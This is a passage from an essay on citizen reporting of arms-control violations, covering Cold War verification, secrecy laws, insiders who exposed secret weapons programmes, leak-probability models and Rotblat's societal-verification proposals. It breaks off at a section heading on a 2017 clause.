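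The treaty on missile defences and the interim agreement on offensive missiles both let each party use its own national technical means, in keeping with generally recognised principles of international law. They protected those means by banning interference and deliberate concealment, but did not define the term or mention satellites. According to *Technology and politics*, a chapter of SIPRI's 1985 study, American officials did not want to reveal some of their methods, and an incomplete list might have left the unlisted ones unprotected. American negotiators thought that Moscow did not want to accept American listening posts in third countries as legitimate. The vague wording also let both sides adopt new sensors without renegotiating.

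The Soviet Union had quietly stopped objecting to satellite photography in 1963. The United States made this easier by waiting until 1978 to admit publicly that it photographed Soviet territory. Governments could not have accepted citizen reporting this quietly, because a reporting system works only if the government tells everyone that they may use it. The 1972 clause did not protect citizens who reported violations either, because it covered only technical means of verification.

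Citizen reporters were also much easier to stop than satellites, and governments that could silence them had little reason to negotiate over citizen reporting. SIPRI suggests that satellite photography won acceptance partly because it was technically difficult to interfere with. It contrasts this with telemetry, the radio data that a missile sends during a test flight, which a government can easily encrypt. The Soviet Union began doing so in the mid-1970s. An understanding attached to the SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, and the two governments then disagreed about which encryption did so.

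Advocates could reply that satellites left the most useful work to citizens. SALT I did not limit missile production or the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States could deploy Minuteman missiles with three warheads and Poseidon missiles with nine or ten without breaking the agreement. In SALT II the two governments dealt with multiple warheads through a counting rule based largely on flight tests, which sensors could observe. The Soviet SS-18, for example, counted as carrying ten warheads although it could have carried many more.

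Satellites can thus explain how governments managed without citizen reports, but not why they accepted weaker treaties when such reports might have helped to check stronger ones. Shearer attributes the absence of a complete nuclear test ban largely to the difficulty of telling small underground explosions from earthquakes. A test needs people to dig, wire and guard the site, but neither government seems to have proposed using reports from these people to tell the two apart.

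### Who decides what is secret

A Soviet engineer who wrote to an inspectorate could have broken several laws at once. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's decree *Responsibility for Disclosure of State Secrets* (1947) set a penalty of eight to twelve years in a labour camp for people who disclosed a state secret they had learned through their work, if the disclosure did not amount to treason or espionage. The USSR Council of Ministers' *List of Information Comprising State Secrets* covered unpublished information about the country's dealings and agreements with foreign states, as well as anything else the Council chose to add, so the government could make evidence of a treaty violation a secret. From 1959 the lists themselves appear to have been secret, so the engineer would not have known for certain what they covered.

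Under a law like Soviet Ukraine's, an informant who accepted the asylum that Clark and Sohn proposed would have committed a second, graver crime. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Article 56 of the UkrSSR Criminal Code*, treason there included a failed attempt to leave the Soviet Union or a refusal to return from a capitalist country.

American law posed fewer obstacles. Louis Henkin, a law professor, examined it in *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law*, which Columbia published in 1958. According to Stein's (1961) review of the book, Henkin concluded that the Constitution would permit an arms treaty and most of the inspection it needed. Congress would have to revise the Atomic Energy Act extensively and grant immunity to people whose answers might incriminate them. Searching a home without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment. Congress could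 also pass a later law that conflicted with the treaty, so it could have withdrawn an informant's protection.

Henkin was much more doubtful about secrecy. Inspection might require the United States to open its installations to foreigners and virtually abolish security classification and prosecutions for espionage. He found "an air of unreality, redolent of Utopia" in discussing such changes, as quoted in *International Inspection* (1959). The same article objects that Melman's suggestion to reward informants conflicts with national definitions of loyalty and treason.

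Henkin preferred to make the American government answerable to the international body and let the government regulate its own citizens. He expected few Americans to hear of the foreign inspectors and fewer to meet them. Inspection by the people, by contrast, required every citizen to know the inspectors' address. Partan recommended several constitutional amendments to remove doubts about letting an outside authority regulate Americans.

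Still, the Constitution was probably not the main obstacle. A citizen who chooses to post a letter raises fewer constitutional problems than an inspector who searches a factory. In 1988 Koplow argued in *Arms Control Inspection* that some proposed inspection methods would need a warrant and that others would be unconstitutional, but by then the American government had agreed to on-site inspection. Henkin himself thought the important obstacles were in foreign policy.

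Portnoy replied that much military secrecy was outdated. Satellites already photographed missile bases, and submarines could survive an attack even if the enemy knew how many there were. Deterrence also required each side to know something about the other's strength. His argument works well for the number and location of missiles, but an engineer might also know their design, their weaknesses or how the armed forces planned to use them. She would have to decide alone which of these facts the inspectorate needed, and her government could not take back a secret she disclosed by mistake.

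This conflicted with the Soviet negotiating position. According to SIPRI, Soviet negotiators wanted all verification to collect only information relevant to specific treaty provisions and to respect a state's right to keep other military information secret. A treaty could limit what an inspector was allowed to open much more easily than what a frightened or angry citizen might write.

The wish to control disclosure explains why governments did not adopt citizen reporting better than the abandonment of complete disarmament as a goal or the arrival of satellites does. Between 1960 and 1991 the two governments accepted photography from space, some interception of missile signals and eventually foreign inspectors at military sites, but they did not accept a right for citizens to decide for themselves when to reveal secrets. The evidence is indirect, because officials seem never to have said publicly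 that this was their reason.

### Open and closed countries

Critics feared that Americans would report their government while Soviet citizens kept quiet. But Wiesner had noticed that the Soviet government could already read a great deal about American weapons in print. Shearer thought it nearly impossible for the United States to plan, build and deploy a banned weapon in secret, and found it understandable that the Soviet government did not want strong verification on both sides.

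Neither government had a strong reason to press for citizen reporting. It would have given the Soviet government little new information while threatening that government's secrecy. The United States had more to gain, but only if Soviet citizens sent in reports. Citizen reporting would have revealed less new information about the United States than critics supposed, but Finkelstein doubted that even an open society would easily accept inspection that might reveal commercial secrets.

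Portnoy supports his more hopeful view of Soviet citizens with Bowen's argument that idealistic researchers, who often saw themselves as somewhat independent of authority, would be weak links in a large secret project. Bowen made an exception for researchers whom the government had intimidated or had chosen for their fanatical patriotism, but a government planning to cheat could do both.

Portnoy also cited the view that Moscow kept secrets largely because it feared a Western first strike. If so, secrecy should have become less important as Soviet missile submarines became harder to destroy, but the Soviet Union encrypted more of its missile test data after 1977. Soviet policy on verification changed substantially only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, which suggests that domestic politics mattered at least as much as the military balance.

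### False reports and repeated crises

False and planted reports were a serious danger that Portnoy's filter did not fully remove. He also saw that passing reports to a rival might reveal military secrets even when no one had broken the treaty.

Governments in these years already made ambiguous accusations about arms control violations, even without a formal role for citizens. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a long list of alleged Soviet violations, including the encryption of missile test data. The United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons, known as "yellow rain", for use in Laos and Cambodia. That charge relied heavily on refugees' accounts, and some scientists later argued that the yellow spots attributed to the poisons were bee droppings. The dispute shows how hard it can be to check testimony from places investigators cannot visit.

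The SALT I treaty on missile defences nevertheless survived the accusations of the 1980s. Governments could tolerate doubtful evidence when they could decide how to use it. They could photograph a suspicious site again, or keep quiet about it until they knew more. An international inspectorate with thousands of letters might have left them less choice, although Portnoy's version would have let the rival government decide which reports to pursue.

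Using citizen reporting only as a supplement at first, as he proposed, would have limited the damage from failures. No government appears to have published an assessment of the likely number of false reports. The practical problems might well have ruined a working system, but there is little sign that officials considered the idea closely enough to reject it because of them.

### Inspectors instead of citizens

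The foreword to *Verification: The Soviet Stance*, by Kokeyev and Androsov of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, describes a "dramatic change" in Soviet policy after 1985. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that Gorbachev accepted an American proposal for a worldwide ban on intermediate- and shorter-range missiles on 22 July 1987. That December the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Verification of Arms Control Agreements* calls the treaty's verification system a stringent new type.

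Inspectors from each country counted the other's declared missiles and watched crews destroy them. They could visit listed sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first. Each side could permanently station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The United States had earlier asked for a much broader right to search suspected sites. It narrowed the demand in August 1987, partly because a complete ban would be easier to check, and partly because officials did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants.

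These visits were physically far more intrusive than a citizen's letter, but governments could control them in ways they could not control citizens. Each side knew the inspectors' names in advance, could object to them and escorted them during visits. The treaty specified where they could go, and at the factory gates they could examine only vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile or one of its stages. Both countries had the same quota of visits, regardless of how willing their people were to talk. The inspections would also end after thirteen years, whereas citizens who had learned to report their government to foreigners might continue.

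Each government also remained the only body that could lawfully speak for its country. An engineer at Votkinsk could watch American inspectors check lorries at the gate and still go to prison for telling them about a secret missile elsewhere. The inspectors could not have searched for that missile, because the treaty gave them no general right to visit undeclared sites. The two governments accepted inspectors but gave citizens no role, so weapons hidden at undeclared sites could still go undetected, which was the problem Melman and Bohn had wanted citizen reporting to solve.

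Inspection did not end Soviet secrecy. Tsypkin (1990) argued in *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* that the Soviet Union would have to reduce secrecy to carry out the new agreements. In 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, Russian authorities arrested the chemist Vil Mirzayanov under a law that punished the disclosure of state secrets with two to five years in prison. The Moscow Times' *Unwelcome Return of State Secrets* questioned whether the violation of an international agreement could be a state secret.

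## What insiders did in real secret weapons programmes

No government set up the reporting system that Melman and Bohn wanted, so nobody knows how many people would have used it. The closest evidence comes from insiders in real secret programmes, who had no legal protection and usually risked prison if they talked. Several governments have hidden programmes with hundreds or thousands of workers for ten or twenty years, although Melman thought a single defector could reveal a secret missile force.

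The table counts the years from the start of the secret work. Many of its figures are estimates.

| Programme | People employed | People who understood the purpose | Who told the public | Who told a foreign government or inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | 125,000 at its peak | A few dozen knew its full extent | US government, after 3 years | Klaus Fuchs and others, within 2 years |
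| Soviet biological weapons, from about 1972 | About 60,000 | 30 of 4,200 at one institute had full clearance | Russian government, after 20 years | Vladimir Pasechnik, after 17 years; Ken Alibek, after 20 |
| Israeli nuclear weapons, from the mid-1960s | About 2,700 at Dimona | About 150 could enter the weapons plant | Mordechai Vanunu, after about 20 years | Nobody known |
| Soviet and Russian nerve agents, from the early 1970s | Not known | Not known | Vil Mirzayanov, after about 20 years | Nobody known before him |
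| South African nuclear weapons, from 1974 | About 300 at the state arms company in the late 1980s | Not known | South African government, after 19 years | Nobody confirmed |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment, from 1981 | Several thousand | Not known | UN inspectors, after 10 years | An Iraqi engineer, after 10 years |
| Iraq's remaining weapons secrets, from 1991 | Not known | Not known | Iraqi government, after 4 years | Hussein Kamel, after 4 years |
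| Iran's Natanz plant, from about 2000 | Not known | Not known | An exile group, after about 2 years | Nobody confirmed |

Of the insiders named in this section, only Vanunu and Mirzayanov went to the public. Most of the others went to a foreign government, which could hide an informant and give him a new life but could also decide who else learned what he knew. A newspaper can make the information public but can rarely protect its source. The planners of citizen reporting had wanted an inspectorate that would protect informants without making them agents of a rival state.

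### Half a million workers and 1,500 leaks

The Manhattan Project shows how large a secret a government can keep from its own public, although it broke no treaty and so its workers had no violation to report. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found from personnel records that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak. Workers kept leaving, so he estimates that about 485,000 people in total had taken part by August 1945. Hundreds of thousands of former employees were therefore probably living elsewhere in the country before the government announced the bomb.

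Most Manhattan Project workers had little to reveal. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a majority did not know what their work would produce. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The 20 Coolest Facts About the Manhattan Project* (2025) repeats an estimate from *Life* magazine that only a few dozen men knew the full extent of the project. More people than that could have exposed it, since many of the scientists at Los Alamos knew they were building a bomb without knowing about every other site.

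The official history of the wartime US atomic bomb project counts more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. On the radio station WQXR, Wellerstein described the case of John Raper, a Cleveland reporter who wrote about the secret town in New Mexico in March 1944. None of these disclosures told the public that the government was building an atomic bomb. An inspectorate might have learned more from them because it would have been looking for such clues.

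Most Americans did not know about the project, and the official history attributes this secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers rather than to punishment. Officials usually reprimanded employees who talked carelessly and warned them about the Espionage Act. But Soviet intelligence followed the project from the inside. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, had volunteered to help the Soviet Union out of communist conviction, and he gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. A British court sentenced him to fourteen years in 1950. He served nine and moved to East Germany.

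### Soviet scientists and the treaty they had not read

The Soviet biological programme is a better test of citizen reporting because it violated a treaty. The Soviet Union began a large new programme to improve germs through genetic engineering at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, many of them under a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people.

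Lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2019) describe Biopreparat's layers of cover stories. Outsiders heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of its work was civilian. People with some clearance heard that it was preparing defences against biological attack. Only those with the highest clearance learned that it was developing weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

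Others besides those 30 probably knew. Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. Scientists without clearance might have been able to report a strong suspicion, but not which weapon their results would go into.

Insiders also needed to know that a treaty banned the work. *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the convention had come into force but left out the articles stating what it prohibited. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. The claim is convenient for people who helped to break the treaty, but the government could easily have kept them ignorant. Melman's plan to advertise the treaty on radio and television would have made this much harder.

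Scientists at the Soviet military institutes knew about the convention, but their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it too. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that every former weapons scientist interviewed for a history of the programme had attended KGB briefings with that message. Some found the briefings crude, but anyone who believed them would have expected a report to foreigners to disarm only their own side.

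Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989. Most accounts date his defection to October, though Zilinskas gives March. In an obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, Wright (2001) credits him with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the programme. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and provided further details.

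Britain and the United States complained privately to Moscow in May 1990 and asked to settle the matter without public discussion. When Alibek brought the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, a reply that denied everything, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Gorbachev continued to deny the programme. Foreign experts visited some sites in 1991, but their hosts misled them about what they saw. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered the programme to stop, but Russia later blocked the visits to military laboratories that it had promised.

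Pasechnik's defection supports Melman's view that one person could expose a programme. But he defected fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and the governments that received his information preferred not to embarrass Gorbachev with it.

### Two men who went to the newspapers

Mordechai Vanunu worked for nearly ten years as a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear research centre in the Negev desert. He had access to the underground plant that separated plutonium and made weapon parts, and secretly took more than 60 photographs there. *Revealed*, the *Sunday Times* article that published his evidence (Hounam, 1986), reports that security staff had become worried about his political contacts with Arab students. The centre made him redundant in November 1985, along with 180 others.

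Vanunu met the *Sunday Times* reporter in Australia, according to Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*. The newspaper questioned Vanunu for four weeks and asked Frank Barnaby, who had worked at the British nuclear weapons laboratory, to look for errors. Barnaby found the details scientifically accurate. Experts used the rates at which material flowed through the plant to estimate that Israel had built 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times the earlier estimate. The newspaper managed to separate a true report from a false one, the problem that troubled Portnoy, but it had photographs, figures and a witness it could question at length, and an inspectorate with one anonymous letter would have found this much harder.

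Israeli agents drugged Vanunu and abducted him on 30 September 1986, five days before the article appeared. He served 18 years in prison, 11 of them in solitary confinement (Hall, 2026, *40 years later*). Israel released him in 2004 but still forbids him to leave the country or speak to foreigners. As with Carl von Ossietzky, the punishment followed a disclosure in print. But Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so Vanunu had exposed a secret, not a treaty violation. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

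Vil Mirzayanov spent decades at the Moscow institute that led research on Soviet chemical weapons. Part of his job was to check for leaked traces of secret chemicals that foreign spies could detect, so he knew about work that the institute hid from many of its other chemists. In articles in 1991 and 1992, he revealed that the institute had developed a new group of nerve agents, now called Novichok, while the government was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him in October 1992 and tried him in secret, but prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994. He later moved to the United States.

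The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature three months after Mirzayanov's arrest. He had already told the public about the Novichok agents, but the treaty's lists of chemicals that states must declare left them out. It took 27 years for member states to agree to add them, in 2019, after attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury.

### South Africa, Iraq and Iran

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this in March 1993. Other governments had long been suspicious, particularly after a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari in 1977, but no worker seems to have told the public. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the public would not know about a nuclear programme that had been kept secret well enough. The table has the same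 limitation, because it can include only programmes that somebody eventually disclosed.

Iraq had joined the NPT, and international inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha to check the material it had declared. During those years, Iraqi scientists worked on secret enrichment in other buildings at the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, an Iraqi engineer reached American forces and described an enrichment method that the Manhattan Project had used. That June, UN inspectors photographed lorries carrying the enrichment equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

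Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and spoke to UN inspectors. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and blamed him for hiding them. Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, which turned out to be largely correct. He went home in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

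Informants may also lie. Another Iraqi, Rafid al-Janabi, whom intelligence officers called "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany and described mobile factories for biological weapons. The American government used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003, but investigators found no such factories, and in 2011 he admitted inventing them. Clark and Sohn had wanted to offer asylum to informants, but governments would have had to offer it without knowing which of them were lying.

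Inspectors in Iraq also tried something close to Bohn's questioning. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave them the right to interview Iraqis in private. By late January they had asked eleven people, and all eleven refused to speak unless an Iraqi official was present or the meeting took place at a government office. American officials treated such refusals as a sign of concealment, although Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles. The scientists may have feared their own government, or that inspectors would misreport what they said.

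In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, described Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz to reporters in Washington. The plant had been under construction for about two years. The group said it had sources inside the country, but many observers suspected that a foreign intelligence service had supplied the information. Any insider may not have understood the plant, because the group described it as a nuclear fuel production site and did not mention enrichment. The safeguards rules Iran then followed did not require it to declare the plant until six months before nuclear material arrived, so building it in secret may not have been a violation. Inspectors later found other nuclear work that Iran should have declared.

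### The chance that somebody reports

The belief that large programmes must leak rests on a simple formula. If *N* people recognise a violation, and each has a chance *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If only one person in 10,000 would ever report (*q* = 0.0001), the chance of at least one report from 40,000 people, the upper end of Melman's estimate, is still about 98 per cent.

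But *N* includes only the people who recognise the violation. If the share of people who understood the programme's purpose was the same as the share with full clearance at Vector, *N* would fall from 40,000 to about 286. With *q* unchanged, the chance of a report would be less than 3 per cent. Domaradski's remark suggests that this share is too low, but even with 4,000 informed people, the chance would be only 33 per cent.

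If screening for loyalty also cut *q* to one in 100,000 for the 286, the chance of a report would fall to about 0.3 per cent. But screening does not always work, because people can change their minds after they are hired. Vanunu had passed his checks years before his political views began to worry the security staff.

The formula also treats people's choices as independent, although colleagues share the same fears. Suppose there is an even chance that the government is so frightening that nobody will report. Otherwise, each of the 40,000 workers has a 0.0002 chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 0.0001, but the chance of at least one report falls to about 50 per cent. Adding more workers would not raise it above 50 per cent, because in the frightening case nobody would report.

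### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate each person's chance of leaking from real cases. He wanted to show that a hoax such as a faked moon landing would soon have fallen apart. In his model, *p* is the chance that one person leaks in a year, accidentally or on purpose. The chance that a secret shared by a constant number of people comes out within *t* years is:

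L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

He used three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. For PRISM he counted 30,000 people and six years before exposure. Assuming the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by then, he calculated that *p* was at least 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million per person per year. The FBI case gave a figure 60 times higher. Even at the lowest rate, at most 1,257 people could share a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

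The Soviet programme does not fit this estimate well. At Grimes's lowest rate, a secret shared by 60,000 people would have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting 17 years. The secret may have lasted by luck, but more likely far fewer than 60,000 people understood the programme, or Soviet workers were more afraid to talk than Americans were.

Grimes acknowledged some of these difficulties. The figure of 30,000 covered the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. He chose it because a larger *N* gives a lower, more cautious estimate of *p*. He also accepted that using only exposed secrets might make *p* too high, though he thought his other assumptions more than offset this. That may be true of American agencies, but he had no cases from a police state.

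Grimes also had to correct his mathematics. In *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the original article, he explained that his equation worked only if the number of conspirators stayed constant. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. The correction did not change his main conclusions. Oddly, the corrected equation still limits the chance of exposure within a year to 63 per cent, even with millions of conspirators, because φ can never exceed 1. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) uses the same expression and still treats leaks as independent events.

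The model also treats any insider leak as the end of the secret. But the Manhattan Project survived more than 1,500 leaks, because a leak ends a secret only if it reaches someone who understands it and wants to use it.

### Why they spoke when they did

Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov all disclosed what they knew between 1989 and 1992. Their programmes had been running for nearly two decades, and there is no sign that their workforces had suddenly grown. At the time, the Soviet state was losing control over its citizens, who could travel and publish more freely. The Iraqi engineer came forward after his government had lost a war. These are only a few cases, but they are what we would expect if fear had been keeping many people quiet at once.

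Being abroad seems to have mattered as well. Of the five named insiders who made disclosures after 1945, only Mirzayanov did so in his own country. Vanunu and Kamel had already left theirs, and Pasechnik and Alibek made their disclosures by defecting. To use Melman's address in the capital, people would have had to report at home, whereas most of these men made disclosures only when they were out of reach, or thought they were. The proposed offer of asylum would have been more useful to insiders than a reward, if they could get out of the country to accept it.

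Some people report wrongdoing despite their fear. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined a random sample from public lists of notable whistle-blowers, including employees of private companies. At least 87 per cent reported for apparently moral reasons, only 13 per cent reported anonymously, and between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. Such lists leave out people who reported without attracting attention and the probably much larger number who saw something wrong and kept quiet.

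An inspectorate can therefore infer fairly little from a programme's size. South Africa's small programme stayed secret for 19 years, but the much larger Soviet one lasted nearly as long before Pasechnik defected. A large workforce makes a report likely only if many of its members understand what they are doing, know that a treaty forbids it, and believe they can report it safely. A cheating government can undermine all three conditions, as the Soviet government did.

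## Rotblat's revival after the Cold War

People began discussing citizen reporting again in the same few years that Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov broke their silence. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project in 1944 and later helped found the Pugwash conferences, argued in 1992 and 1993 that the Cold War had made the idea hopeless but that governments could now try it. Melman, Clark and Sohn had wanted citizens to police the abolition of nearly all weapons, but Rotblat applied the idea only to a ban on nuclear weapons.

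### A second check at zero

Rotblat wanted citizen reporting as a second system alongside technical inspection, because a government that kept a few warheads when nobody else had any could use them for blackmail. He expected the inspection instruments to improve, particularly if former weapon designers worked on them, but not to become perfect.

If inspectors caught 95 of every 100 violations, the upper end of what Rotblat thought states accepted for other weapons, citizens would have to expose four of the remaining five to leave only one undetected. Those five would probably be the smallest and best hidden, such as a few warheads held back from an old stockpile. Few people would know about them, so citizens could also miss them, even though citizen reporting and inspection use different methods.

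Rotblat also assumed that states would negotiate abolition only once they trusted one another and the United Nations could enforce its decisions. Few governments would want to cheat in such a world, so citizen reporting would matter most if relations later got worse. A law passed while relations were good might still help then, because people would know about it and a government would have to repeal it openly.

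Rotblat wanted reporting to be both a right and a civic duty, written into the treaty and into national law. He answered the objection that this infringed sovereignty by noting that Britain had accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own. But British courts were independent enough to apply that law against their government, and a state that hides warheads may have no such courts. He suggested putting a reporting clause into every new treaty negotiated and seeing whether states would accept it.

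### Scientists who watch other scientists

Rotblat proposed organisations of scientists and engineers so that verification would not depend only on chance witnesses. These organisations would keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills, and note when they changed jobs or stopped publishing. The organisations would also look for new university projects that lacked a proper justification. Plants that enriched uranium or handled spent reactor fuel would be open to them as well as to international inspectors.

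Something like this worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. But scientists also stop publishing because they retire or join a company. If a register held 20,000 names and one in twenty stopped publishing each year, the watchdogs would have 1,000 cases to explain. Thirty scientists who had joined a secret project would be hard to pick out unless they shared a speciality or had moved to the same town. A government could also have its weapons scientists publish harmless work as cover, and Biopreparat did enough civilian research to make that possible.

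Rotblat expected banned weapons work to become harder to hide once weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California had closed or turned to civilian work, because their lawful secrecy would end. However, a treaty limited to nuclear weapons would leave other military research secret, and a physicist could hide banned work there. General and complete disarmament would have ended that secrecy too.

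### Saddam Hussein's two choices

Rotblat's hard case was a dictatorship like Saddam Hussein's Iraq. He argued that if Iraq stayed out once most states had signed, those states would take this as a declaration that it wanted the bomb and would respond with sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier.

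Iraq's record does little to support the second half of this argument. Iraq had joined the NPT and cheated anyway, and the first Iraqis whom inspectors asked for private interviews in 2002 and 2003 refused. An office in Baghdad is little use to people who think the police are watching it. Sanctions and inspections may have done more to disarm Iraq, since it turned out to have no stockpiles left by 2003.

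### Hoaxes, names and money

Rotblat proposed guarding against hoaxes and planted reports by ignoring anonymous reports, checking the good faith of each person who made a report before acting on it, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. He wrote that an inspectorate could learn to deal with hoaxes, as communities were learning to do with hoax calls about bombs on aircraft.

But police do not ignore a bomb warning because the caller gives no name. They consider how specific it is and often search anyway, because ignoring a real threat could be disastrous. An anonymous report of a hidden warhead can deserve investigation for the same reason. Knowing an informant's name also does not reliably expose a lie. German intelligence officers knew who "Curveball" was, and a cheating government could have agents make false reports under their real names and job titles.

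A great advantage of a named witness is that inspectors can go back with more questions, as the *Sunday Times* did with Vanunu. Callers to Bohn's anonymous telephone offices would have been harder to question, but they would have risked much less. An inspectorate could accept both kinds of report and treat the anonymous ones only as leads. If a caller describes what is in the basement of a particular building, inspectors can check without knowing who called.

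Rotblat accepted that financial rewards might sometimes help, but he thought people should report from moral obligation and was sure only about paying their expenses. He did not discuss compensating informants who lost their jobs or had to leave the country. Compensation would encourage false reports less than a reward would, since it would only replace what a person had lost.

### Two treaties without a reporting clause

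Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, too early for Rotblat's suggestion to affect it. According to *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000), it was the first arms control treaty that specifically required each party to "enact penal legislation" against banned activities by people on its territory. A chemist who makes nerve gas therefore commits a crime, but the convention does not appear to require her colleagues to tell the international body, or to protect those who do. Russia was prosecuting Mirzayanov when it signed the convention in January 1993.

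The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was a better opportunity to adopt Rotblat's proposal, because its negotiators started work after he had published it. The treaty obliges governments to take "any necessary measures" to stop people from carrying out nuclear explosions. Dorn and Scott list no duty to report and no protection for informants among the compliance provisions of either treaty. They suggest that future disarmament treaties could protect whistle-blowers in ways borrowed from other branches of international law.

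They also point out that criminal laws achieve little where courts will not rule against the government, although such laws may make leaders worry about what will happen to them later. That worry could also help citizen reporting, if officials thought a future government might punish them for silencing an informant.

### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The most detailed text on citizen reporting is the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that no state has signed. Lawyers, scientists and physicians from several non-governmental organisations drafted it, and Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations in 1997. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) helped to publish it with a commentary. IPPNW's *Security and Survival* (1999) describes protecting people who report crimes as "a vital component" of the model and uses Rotblat's term for it. In 2007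 Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version with the same reporting clauses, which the United Nations circulated.

The main clause reads: "Persons shall report any violations of this Convention to the Agency." The Agency is the model's inspectorate, and the duty overrides national security laws and employment contracts. In return, the model offers informants several protections:

- Their government may not arrest, prosecute or try them for giving the information.
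- Employers may not discriminate against them.
- If a national authority rules against them because of their report, they may appeal to the Agency, whose decision is final.
- If they are in danger at home, every other party must offer them asylum.
- If they confess to a violation before the Agency has heard of it from anyone else, they may escape punishment.

Bohn's plan had offered no such amnesty. But the model leaves the decision to the Agency, so a frightened engineer would not know in advance what it would decide. Governments would also have to include the convention's rules in the training of relevant staff. Such training would have made it harder for Biopreparat's scientists to claim that nobody had told them about a ban.

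The drafters put square brackets around three provisions to be negotiated later: the clause on rewards, the promise to keep reports confidential until someone faces formal charges, and the requirement that informants act in good faith. About forty years after Melman's study, supporters of citizen reporting still had not settled whether to pay informants or how long to keep their reports secret.

The protection for informants has gaps. Immunity from prosecution covers anyone who reports a "suspected violation", but the asylum clause mentions only a person "reporting a violation". Read literally, that clause would exclude an informant who had made an honest mistake. Under the model, the Agency's staff should also try to clear up doubts with the accused state before taking them to the Agency's Executive Council, even if the doubts came from a confidential source. As with Portnoy's filter, a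 government might work out from the questions who had talked.

### Treason law in Germany

Dieter Deiseroth, a German judge who wrote about the legal position of whistle-blowers, took up Rotblat's idea in *Societal Verification: Wave of the Future?* (2000). Germany had already changed the law under which the Weimar courts convicted journalists. Since 1968, its criminal code has excluded certain illegal activities from the definition of a state secret, including breaches of agreed arms limits that Germany is hiding from its treaty partners.

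If Carl von Ossietzky published Walter Kreiser's article on the illegal air force today, a court could not treat the violation itself as a state secret. But anyone who passes such a fact to a foreign power, and so seriously endangers the country's security, can still be punished as a traitor. Whether an international inspectorate would count as a foreign power is debatable. The code gives some protection for telling the public but much less for telling another government. This provision does not require anyone to report.

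### The Rotblat clause of 2017

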